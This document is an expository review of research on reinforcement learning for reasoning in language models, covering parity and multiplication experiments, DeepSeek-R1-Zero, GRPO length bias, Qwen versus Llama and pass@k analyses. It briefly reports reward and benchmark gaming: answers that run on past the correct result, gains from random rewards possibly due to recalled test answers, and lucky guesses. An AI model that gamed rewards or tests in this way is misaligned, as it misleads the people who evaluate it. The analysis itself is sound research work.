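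As with parity, the model had learned the long form and wrote it about as often as it occurred in the data. The short answers now added almost nothing. The product of two n-digit numbers has up to 2n digits, so a random guess is right with probability 10^(−2n), or one in ten billion for 5-digit numbers. Sampled accuracy is therefore

p_cot × 1 + (1 − p_cot) × 10^(−2n) ≈ p_cot.

Greedy decoding became unstable near p_cot = 0.5, whereas the threshold for parity was 1/3. Tsilivis and colleagues do not derive the new value, but the answer format explains it. In parity, a short answer often starts with the same token as a long one, while in multiplication a short answer starts with hash signs and a long one with a digit. That digit is easy to predict because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Greedy decoding therefore chooses the long form when p_cot exceeds 1 − p_cot, which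 happens above 0.5.

The team then switched to GRPO, with four rollouts per problem and a reward of 1 only if the whole answer matched. Greedy accuracy rose quickly from about 0% to about 100%, and the answers grew longer. This happened for most combinations of digit count and p_cot, provided the checkpoint's answers already correlated somewhat with the correct ones. On 4-digit numbers, RL succeeded from at least one checkpoint at every value of p_cot, but it failed from checkpoints that were too early.

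RL could start from a greedy accuracy of zero because it samples its answers. If a quarter of samples are right, 68% of groups of four contain both a success and a failure. If only 10% are right, 34% of groups still do. The signal is also cleaner than in parity, because nearly every answer that passes is long.

As with parity, RL sharpened an ability to multiply that the model already had. Sampling already gave right answers before RL. Tsilivis and colleagues present multiplication as a case where RL produces an ability that appears almost absent during pre-training, but this holds only for greedy decoding.

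### The seven-digit failure

The hardest setting combined 7-digit numbers with p_cot = 0.1. None of the three models, trained from different random seeds, learned the long form, even after 38 GPU hours. RL then had nothing to amplify and also failed.

The training data did contain correct demonstrations. About 80,800 of the 808,000 examples, or a tenth, were worked multiplications, and the model went through them 50 times. On 4-digit numbers, RL succeeded after only 15 passes with the same share of worked examples. The failed models had as many demonstrations, but each was almost three times as long. RL needs a model that can already produce a solution, and training on solutions doesn't guarantee that it can.

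A model could learn much of the procedure and still almost never earn a reward. Suppose it produces the long form 10% of the time, the working has 150 tokens, errors are independent, and any wrong token makes the answer wrong.

| Accuracy per token | Long answers that are right | All samples that are right | Groups of four with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.005% | about 1 in 5,500 |
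| 99% | 22% | 2.2% | about 1 in 12 |
| 99.9% | 86% | 8.6% | about 3 in 10 |

These figures are illustrative, since the study does not report accuracy per token for the failed runs. They suggest why sampled accuracy jumps instead of rising gradually. A small gain in the accuracy of each step greatly increases the accuracy of a 150-step chain, and errors rarely cancel out in multiplication, although they can in parity.

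Greedy accuracy would not have predicted the failure, because at p_cot = 0.1 it is close to zero both before and after a model learns the long form. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test problems would distinguish the two cases, since about 100 answers would be right after the model learns the long form and almost certainly none before. Longer pre-training made success more likely for parity at p_cot = 0.05 and might have done the same for the 7-digit models, but the experiment does not settle this. How much pre-training RL needs also depends on the task and the data. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, in *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, found RL effective from very early checkpoints of a language model.

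Two software faults also produced zeros. By default, the team's RL library left dropout on while the model generated its rollouts. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With it on, the model produced no correct answers, even in the first RL iteration, so the team had to turn it off before RL could work. The other fault affected some early 4-digit checkpoints at p_cot = 0.5. The model learned to give the right product, which the reward function accepted, but then kept writing until it reached the length limit. The evaluation program counted these answers as wrong and recorded a failure of RL. A success rate of zero can therefore come from the sampling code or the checker even when the model has the ability.

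### Llama with one worked solution in twenty

Tsilivis and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. They divided GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with written solutions, into one half for SFT and one half for RL. In the SFT half, they removed the working from most of the solutions and left only the answer.

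As before, p_cot is the share of examples that keep their working. A few sentences in the paper describe it as the share that lose their working, but that doesn't fit the results, since the runs with p_cot = 1 serve as the baseline with full working. In the main run p_cot was 0.05. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so the model saw fewer than 200 worked solutions during SFT.

Early in SFT, the model gave short answers and was usually wrong. Accuracy and answer length both rose as SFT went on, but accuracy levelled off below that of the best model trained on full working. GRPO then quickly raised accuracy to that model's level, even when it started from the checkpoint saved after one pass through the SFT data, and answers became longer as accuracy rose.

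The team plot the number of RL samples this took but do not state it, so the answers they print from the run that started after one SFT pass are used here for a rough estimate. Nearly all the answers are short and wrong at step 1, some are longer at step 58, and the great majority are long and correct by about step 117. If each step used 32 answers to one problem, as the reported batch size suggests, 117 steps required about 3,700 answers. That is close to the number of examples in one SFT pass, and 30 such passes had not been enough to reach the baseline.

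The first of these printed groups also shows how noisy the process is. The problem asks for a girl's age, which is 13. Only one of the 32 answers is right, and its only working is "could not solve the problem". The one answer that attempts a full solution gets the age wrong and leaves out the required tags, so it gets 0 points. Wrong answers in the correct format get 10 points, and the lucky guess gets 100. GRPO's formula gives the lucky guess an advantage of about +5.5, the attempted solution about −0.8, and the other wrong answers about −0.15. This group therefore pushes the model away from writing out its working. RL still moved the model toward long answers, presumably because they were right more often over many groups.

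### Recovered solutions and later gains

After reaching the baseline, the model kept improving and its answers grew longer still. By step 4,676 they no longer resembled the GSM8K solutions. Many began with "We have the following information" and listed every fact in the problem before doing any arithmetic. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that RL first recovered the style of the worked solutions from SFT and later drew on material from pre-training.

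The evidence for the first phase is good. SFT on mostly bare answers had taught the model to skip the working, and RL reversed this in roughly a hundred steps. By then, the answers looked like the worked examples from SFT. The model probably knew most of the arithmetic already, and those examples, fewer than 200 in all, may mainly have taught it to put its working between the tags. The runs therefore do not show that it learned its mathematics from them.

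Runs with other values of p_cot help separate the two sources. With p_cot = 0, the SFT data contained no working, and RL succeeded from only two of seven checkpoints. In those two runs, the model must have drawn on something from pre-training, but its answers did not get longer, so it had not returned to long solutions. With p_cot = 0.01, or fewer than 40 worked solutions, answers grew longer and accuracy rose from almost every checkpoint. The two exceptions, after 1 and 10 passes of SFT, kept their short answers and levelled off at low accuracy. At 5% and above, RL worked consistently, and the checkpoints ended with similar accuracy and length. Pre-training alone was sometimes enough, but a few demonstrations made RL much more reliable.

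The case that the later gains come from pre-training is weaker, because it rests mainly on a change in the style of the answers, which does not show where the change came from. During RL the model also practised on problems not seen in SFT, which could have made its reasoning more accurate. The baseline model imitated GSM8K's written solutions, so beating it requires only a better way of working than those solutions use. RL on the original Llama model, without SFT, would show how much pre-training contributes by itself, but every RL run started from an SFT checkpoint.

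### MATH and models that had probably seen it

The last experiments used MATH, a set of harder high-school problems, and two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The overall pattern was similar. SFT with little working left the models below the full-working baseline, and RL produced the largest relative gains where p_cot was smallest. Answers grew longer as accuracy rose. The team cut off the curves before the RL runs collapsed, and attributes the collapse to too high a learning rate.

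Printed answers from the 3-billion-parameter model, at p_cot = 0.01, show the change over about fifteen steps. At step 87, the model was putting short calculations, mostly wrong, inside the answer itself. One of these, "20 + 8", earned 20 points instead of the usual 10 because the checker gave partial credit for containing the right answer, 20. At step 92, on another problem, 18 of 20 answers gave the same wrong number, and the only right answer was one of the few that showed any working. By step 102, the model was writing long solutions like those in the SFT data, and several were correct.

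By step 181 of a run with the same p_cot, the 8-billion-parameter model was also writing longer answers, but they did not follow the format it had learned in SFT. Tsilivis and colleagues think this suggests that the gains came from outside the SFT data. They believe that Meta had trained both models heavily on MATH before release. If so, even a solution in the SFT style could come from that earlier training, so the MATH runs cannot show how much RL recovered from the few worked solutions in the experiment.

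## Open language models: growth in accuracy and length, and why families differ

Tsilivis and colleagues wrote the training data for their parity and multiplication models themselves. Most research on RL for reasoning starts instead from a large base model that a company has released without its data, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. The small models became more accurate and gave longer answers after RL, and this pattern became famous through DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a run that started from one of these large base models. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and Guo, Yang and colleagues later presented it in Nature in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

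### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The team skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly, which researchers now call R1-Zero-like training. They prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to the use of the tags, and did not depend on length.

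Each of the run's 10,400 steps used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the model learned from about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, its accuracy on a single sampled answer rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several sampled answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. Average answer length also increased.

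The base model was far from the zero-reward case. If it had solved every problem with probability 0.156, 93% of groups of 16 attempts would have included at least one correct answer. Real problems vary in difficulty, and the AIME problems were not the training set, but results on MATH support the same conclusion. On the hardest of MATH's five levels, accuracy was about 55% near the start of training and rose to about 90%.

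According to the appendices of DeepSeek's revised report of January 2026, the base model was pre-trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, with a substantial amount of mathematics and code. Some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include on purpose. The team believes that this exposure to worked reasoning lets the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, from which RL can pick out the good ones. Tsilivis and colleagues tested a similar explanation on parity, but nobody has counted the worked solutions in DeepSeek's data.

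Early in the project, DeepSeek also tried RL on two smaller models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 16 billion that uses only some of them for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers grew longer but became repetitive. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve, and DeepSeek concludes that RL from a base model works only if the model is large enough.

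One of DeepSeek's experiments weakens that conclusion. Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 RL updates, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore benefit from RL, so size alone does not explain the early failures. RL may still be a poor use of computation at this scale. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 through RL, but 72.6% through SFT on answers from DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero.

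Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quoted a researcher who called R1 "quite influential". Many groups tried to reproduce its rise in both accuracy and response length on smaller models.

### Do longer answers mean better reasoning?

DeepSeek presents the longer answers as the model learning to think for longer, "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation". The team cut answers off at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point, which supports part of DeepSeek's reading, because the extra room helped the model solve problems. But the jump also means that the growth in length was partly due to the team raising the limit.

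Length can also grow for reasons that have nothing to do with better reasoning, such as the selection seen on parity. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another cause in the GRPO formula itself. The usual version averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so every token of answer i carries the weight

Aᵢ / |oᵢ|,

where Aᵢ is the advantage and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens. Take two wrong answers with advantage −1, one 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. Each token of the short answer gets a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.001. Now suppose the two answers are identical up to some token, where one starts to wrap up and the other begins a new attempt. The update pushes down the choice to wrap up ten times as hard as the choice to go on, even though both led to a wrong answer. Over many updates, the model's wrong answers get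 longer. Among right answers the effect is reversed, because a short one gets more weight per token, and the model comes to prefer brevity where it succeeds.

The correction, which Liu and colleagues named Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

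Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using MATH problems. Answers grew longer with both methods as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter than GRPO's, and it was no less accurate. So the bias explains some of the growth in length, particularly the later part, but not all of it.

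The bias is also common outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies, and all five divided by answer length, although the PPO formula does not. It is unclear whether the bias affected R1-Zero. The formula in DeepSeek's report has no division by length, and the released weights and inference code do not show how DeepSeek's training program computed the loss.

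A long answer isn't a sign of a good one, even in a model that uses length well. On 2024 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning for simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest, so its longest answers tend to be on the problems it is most likely to get wrong.

### Reflective phrases before RL

In DeepSeek's best-known example of a new behaviour, which the team calls an "aha moment", R1-Zero interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait" and starts again. The team counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000, close to the point where the length limit doubled. If these are raw counts, longer answers alone would raise them.

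Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions with DeepSeek's own prompt and found a fair number of self-reflections before any RL, including "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." Nearly all the other base models they tested produced such phrases too. On the same questions, R1-Zero reflected more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did.

These findings are compatible with DeepSeek's counts, since RL can make a rare behaviour common, as it did with long chains on parity. But they weigh against the idea that RL created reflection, and against using the word "wait" to measure reasoning.

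### The same recipe on Qwen and Llama

Most of the successful small-scale reproductions used Qwen models. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same RL setup, using GRPO on about 8,000 MATH problems with 16 rollouts each and a length limit of 4,096 tokens. Qwen's accuracy improved substantially on everything from grade-school to competition problems, and its correct answers grew steadily longer. Llama gained little and got worse on GSM8K. It typically stated a final answer first, then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

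Llama had enough successes to learn from. With four worked examples in the prompt, its base model solved 7.4% of MATH500, a set of 500 MATH test problems. At that rate, 71% of groups of 16 would contain at least one right answer, although the rate under the RL prompt may have been lower. The problem may have been that most of Llama's right answers were guesses stated at the outset, in which case RL would have reinforced guessing. This would also fit the result of Tsilivis and colleagues, who got large gains from the same Llama model after SFT on a few worked solutions.

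Researchers have suggested that Qwen might have several things Llama lacks, including mathematical knowledge, practice with questions and answers, and habits of checking and retrying. Alibaba and Meta have not published the data needed to confirm this, so researchers add one of these things to Llama and test whether RL then works.

### Countdown: habits matter more than right answers

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested the habits with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game needs little mathematical knowledge, which helps separate how a model searches from what it knows.

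Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started at a similar low accuracy. After 250 steps of PPO with four rollouts per puzzle, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate from around step 30. The team used another language model to look for four habits in the answers:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that has failed
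- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before RL began. Even a 70-billion-parameter Llama rarely backtracked.

The team then briefly fine-tuned the models on Countdown solutions written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a step they call priming, before running the same RL. Five sets showed different combinations of habits, each including backtracking. Two control sets had no reasoning. One left the chain of thought empty, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to match the length of the real solutions. Another set showed all four habits but contained only solutions with wrong answers.

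| Llama-3.2-3B before RL | Result of RL on Countdown |
|---|---|
| No priming | about 30% |
| Empty or placeholder reasoning | about 30–35% |
| Correct solutions with all four habits | similar to Qwen or better |
| Wrong solutions with all four habits | the same as with correct solutions |

The placeholder result is further evidence that length is not the cause of improvement. The wrong-solution result is more surprising, but it makes sense partly because Countdown gives the target in the question, so a model can check its own attempts. If each attempt works 5% of the time, and the model can recognize success and try again after a failure, an answer that allows ten independent attempts succeeds about 40% of the time. A wrong solution that tries several combinations, rejects each one and moves on still demonstrates this procedure. RL can then reward the answers in which one of the attempts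 works. Consistent with this explanation, RL strengthened backtracking and verification in the model primed with all four habits, while the other two faded.

The placeholder controls removed all arithmetic along with the habits, so on their own they do not show which of the two mattered. To separate them better, Gandhi and colleagues sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, by whether they contained the four habits. A Qwen model rewrote both groups in the same question, thought and answer format, giving two sets of 8.3 million tokens each. Under RL, Llama matched Qwen's performance on Countdown after further pre-training on the set with the habits, but improved little after further pre-training on the set without them. Both sets contained mathematics and the same model rewrote both, so the habits are the most likely cause of the difference.

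Gandhi and colleagues conclude that such habits affect whether RL works. The evidence supports this for a 3-billion-parameter Llama on Countdown. Backtracking may help much less on problems where a model cannot easily tell whether an attempt has succeeded.

### OctoThinker: 220 billion tokens of preparation

School and competition mathematics requires more knowledge than Countdown, so Wang and colleagues mid-trained Llama on a much larger scale. In their initial experiments, they trained each version of Llama-3.2-3B on 20 billion tokens, then applied the same RL stage to every version.

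The choice of mathematical web pages made a large difference. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a filtered and rewritten collection, led to significant gains under RL, while FineMath-4plus led to only marginal ones. The model trained on FineMath-4plus also fell into the same repetition as the original Llama. Liu and colleagues had obtained much better RL results from a Llama-3.2-3B already trained on FineMath. The two teams used different prompts, versions of GRPO and mid-training, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they do make it hard to rank the datasets in general.

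Replacing a tenth of the web pages with questions and long worked solutions improved RL further but made it unstable: accuracy dropped suddenly and response length rose sharply. The team steadied training by raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 to 4,096 and then 8,192 tokens. Short worked solutions helped only after the team added instruction-following data, about 1% of the mixture.

In the first stage of the final recipe, Llama trained on 200 billion tokens, nearly three quarters of them from an enlarged version of the MegaMath collection. The second stage added 20 billion tokens and had three versions, in which 30% of the data was long solutions, short solutions or a mixture of both. The scores below are for the 3-billion-parameter models before RL, with worked examples in the prompt for GSM8K and MATH500.

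| Base model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of four main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.2-3B | 30.5% | 7.4% | 10.6% |
| After the first stage | 56.0% | 22.4% | 21.7% |
| Long solutions | 56.1% | 25.8% | 23.5% |
| Short solutions | 63.3% | 31.4% | 25.5% |
| Mixture | 64.4% | 30.8% | 27.3% |

Before RL, the long-solution model had the lowest average of the three. After RL, it performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two were slightly behind. In a separate run of 100 billion tokens, the checkpoints at 70 and 100 billion scored about the same before RL, but the later one did better after it. A base model's accuracy on a standard test therefore doesn't fully predict how much RL will improve it. How the model approaches a problem also matters, as it did on Countdown.

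OctoThinker shows that Llama's architecture and size do not prevent it from benefiting from RL. It provides less evidence about where long reasoning comes from, because some of the long solutions in its training data were outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning models, so Llama was partly learning to imitate the products of earlier RL. Some of the question sets were also derived from GSM8K and MATH, which made the mid-training data similar to the tests. Gandhi and colleagues' model needed 8.3 million tokens to match Qwen on Countdown, while OctoThinker used over 26,000 times as many to match Qwen on mathematics.

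### Starting scores depend on the prompt

Researchers measure gains from RL against the base model's score, which for Qwen depends heavily on the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested the math versions of Qwen2.5 with greedy decoding and several prompt templates, the fixed text placed around each question.

| Prompt | 1.5B model, average of five tests | 7B model, average of five tests | 7B model on MATH500 |
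|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 26.5% | 50.6% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero template | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the MATH500 problems with DeepSeek's template and more than two thirds with no template. Qwen's developers had used question-and-answer data in pre-training. Liu and colleagues suspect that each question in that data was directly followed by its answer, so a question without a template most closely resembles what the model was trained on.

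They then ran RL on the smaller model with three of these prompts. With a suitable set of problems, all three runs reached an average of about 40%. That is 32 points above the model's score before RL with DeepSeek's template, but only 7 points above its score with the bare question. Most of the 32-point gain came from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed.

Results from different sets of training problems support this interpretation. With Qwen's own template, the model did best after training on GSM8K, whose grade-school problems are much easier than the tests and could hardly have taught it competition mathematics. With DeepSeek's template, which suited the model badly, training on narrow problem sets led to lower final scores, and the model needed a broader set to recover.

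### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained models on rewards unrelated to good reasoning. Some were random, some depended only on format, and some favoured wrong answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on faulty rewards, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse.

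If a coin toss decides the reward, each answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as an equally large negative one, so the expected update should be zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one batch can move a token's probability.

Suppose the clipping limit is 20%. Once a token's probability exceeds 1.2 times its value when the model wrote the batch, clipping blocks updates that would raise it further but still allows those that lower it. Below 0.8 times that value, clipping does the opposite. Under random rewards, upward and downward updates cancel out between these limits, so only the updates beyond them have a net effect. A token that started at 10% gets pushed back down once it passes 12%. One that started at 90% would have to pass 108%, which is impossible, so it can rise freely. Common tokens can therefore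 gain probability more easily than rare ones, and the model drifts toward what it already does most.

Whether this drift helps depends on the approach the model already uses most. Shao and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math has a strong tendency to write its reasoning in the style of computer code, and that in this model the tendency correlates with correct answers. In a model whose most common approach is a poor one, the same drift would be useless or harmful.

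Other researchers think the model was recalling answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH500 problems when given 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains, and on AIME 2025 most of the gain from random rewards disappeared. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that useless rewards switch Qwen from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers, and searches the model's layers for where this happens.

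There are also doubts about the clipping argument and the baseline. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that finds the clipping bias too small to provide a useful signal and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, which it attributes to the models' strength. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. It also warns that small prompt changes, such as omitting the instruction to box the answer, can shift Qwen's starting score substantially. Liu and colleagues found that dropping Qwen's own template raised the same 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score by 18.4 points without any training, nearly as much as random rewards did.

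A reply from October 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, applies RL to successive checkpoints from pre-training and mid-training to test when random rewards begin to work. The earliest checkpoints barely improve under either correct or random rewards. Later ones improve under correct rewards but hardly at all under random ones. By mid-training, some runs with random rewards also reach high accuracy. The proposed explanation is that a model first acquires the knowledge a task needs and only later combines it into an ability it can readily use. On this account, random rewards can bring out the finished ability, but an earlier model still needs to learn from the reward which answers are right.

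*Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. Under every rival explanation, whatever raised the score was already in the model, whether it was a good method or a memorized answer, because a random reward contains no information about mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did.

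### Drawing conclusions without the pre-training data

Comparing Qwen and Llama directly cannot establish why RL works better on Qwen, because their training data differ in the amount, kind and format of mathematics, and perhaps in how many test problems they included. Experiments that add data to Llama are more informative because Meta's original training is the same in every version. They show that certain additions are enough to make RL work on Llama, but not that RL works on Qwen for the same reason. There may be more than one way to make RL work, since adding reasoning habits was enough on Countdown, while OctoThinker mostly added mathematics.

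Tests written after a model's release can rule out memorized answers. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, so it cannot have seen the AIME 2025 problems in pre-training. After RL it solved 18.1% of them, compared with 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek removed about six million texts that overlapped with test problems from its mathematical pre-training data but acknowledges that paraphrases may have remained. DeepSeek-R1's 75% score on AIME 2025 is therefore stronger evidence of real problem-solving than its similar score on the 2024 exam.

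However, testing a model on new problems does not show whether its method is new. R1-Zero could have learned the method it used on a 2025 problem from worked solutions to older problems in its pre-training data, which contained 14.8 trillion tokens. Researchers can sample the base model many times to see whether it already solved such problems occasionally, but they need to know or control the training data to find out what it had been taught.

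## Comparing many samples before and after training: old abilities or new ones

On a single attempt, a model trained with RL usually beats the base model it started from. When both get hundreds of attempts, the base model often does better. *DeepSeekMath* had reported this for one model, and Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found it in every model family they tested. They concluded that current RL methods make existing reasoning more reliable but add no new reasoning. Other researchers dispute this, partly because they disagree about what the samples contain and what should count as new.

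### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that an earlier project had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They tested other pairs on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and k, the number of samples per problem, went up to 1,024.

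The RL models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up once k reached the tens or hundreds, then went ahead. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two RL models known for high AIME scores led their base models by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but lost that lead as k increased.

Average accuracy can rise while coverage falls because RL can raise the success rate on some problems and lower it on others. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. If RL changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%, average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern on Minerva, where RL brought more problems close to 100% success but also left more at zero. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to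 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Less varied output explains only part of the loss. When the team raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 also helped a little. Six RL algorithms gave similar results.

Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's answers, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers scored well above its base model at every k. Large-k tests can therefore detect new abilities, and a model of this size still had room to gain them. Yue and colleagues infer that the teacher model supplied reasoning patterns that RL could not obtain.

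### What a large k can detect

Pass@k at large k measures which problems a model can solve at all, however unreliably. A high score doesn't show that the model is useful, since someone without an answer key couldn't tell which attempt was right.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would have a pass@1024 of 64%. Guessing helps the base model more than the RL model because its answers are more varied, so the same number of samples contains more distinct guesses. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of final answers over 32 samples per question and found that RL reduced it, in one model from 1.30 to 0.66. Lucky guesses could therefore be part of the reason the base model overtakes the RL model at large k, even if RL removed no abilities.

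Yue and colleagues checked in two ways whether lucky guesses could explain the result. The curves also crossed in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one for five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL model for four of six. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although the AIME check covers very few problems.

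Their perplexity analysis is weaker evidence. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log π per token, and it is lower when a model predicts a text better. For two AIME problems, the team sampled 16 answers each from a base model and its RL version, then measured the base model's perplexity on them. The RL answers were about as predictable to the base model as its own most predictable answers, which the team takes as evidence that the base model could already have written them.

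However, an average can hide one decisive step. If a 1,000-token solution contains a single token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%. The text could still have low perplexity, even though the base model would almost never write it.

### Which problems a model gains and loses

An average pass@k also hides cases where a model starts solving some problems and stops solving others. Wu and colleagues therefore compared models problem by problem, counting a problem as solved if at least one sample passed the check. They drew 1,024 to 16,384 samples per problem for most models and 256 for OLMo.

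| RL model | Solved before and after RL | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, but it could still solve most of the problems it had solved before training, often far more reliably. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier ProRL model solved 96% of problems in one attempt, while its base model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved all of them. On a task about counting animals' legs, the same RL model solved 28% in one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the RL model solved 30% and the base model 40%.

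Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, a batch of 8,192 attempts has a 63% chance of containing a success. If two such batches from the same model were compared, the problem would appear gained in 23% of comparisons and lost in another 23%. Chance produces gains and losses equally often, so it cannot explain 175 losses against 48 gains, but it could explain 23 losses against 16 gains. Wu and colleagues also warn that with this many samples, even rare mistakes by the checker can make a problem look solved.

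They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with SFT and, separately, with DAPO. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt per problem and SFT scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, SFT reached 66.9%, while DAPO reached 55.2%, below the base model's 63.2%. SFT maintained or increased coverage on all six tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. Training on these problems therefore does not necessarily reduce coverage, but SFT had the advantage of worked solutions to copy, whereas RL had only the model's own attempts.

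### Most of the gain without training

If RL only sharpens the base model's probabilities, a different way of sampling should produce much the same gain. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling whole answers in proportion to

p(y)^α,

where p(y) is the base model's probability for the complete answer y. They set α = 4, so an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as likely to be chosen.

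Lowering the temperature also favours probable text, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose token A has probability 0.4 and leads to a single answer, while token B has probability 0.6 and leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. At temperature ¼, the weights are 0.4⁴ for A and 0.6⁴ for B, so the model chooses A only 16% of the time. Power sampling weights complete answers instead, which gives 0.4⁴ for A and 3 × 0.2⁴ for B, so it chooses A 84% of the time. It can therefore favour a less probable first token if that token leads to one especially probable answer.

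Nobody can compute these weights for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. The model writes a block of text, picks a random earlier position and rewrites everything after it. An acceptance rule chooses between the two versions based on their probabilities under the base model, correcting for how likely the sampler was to propose each. This process is repeated ten times per block and uses no reward or correct answer.

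| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one final answer | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO trained on MATH | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

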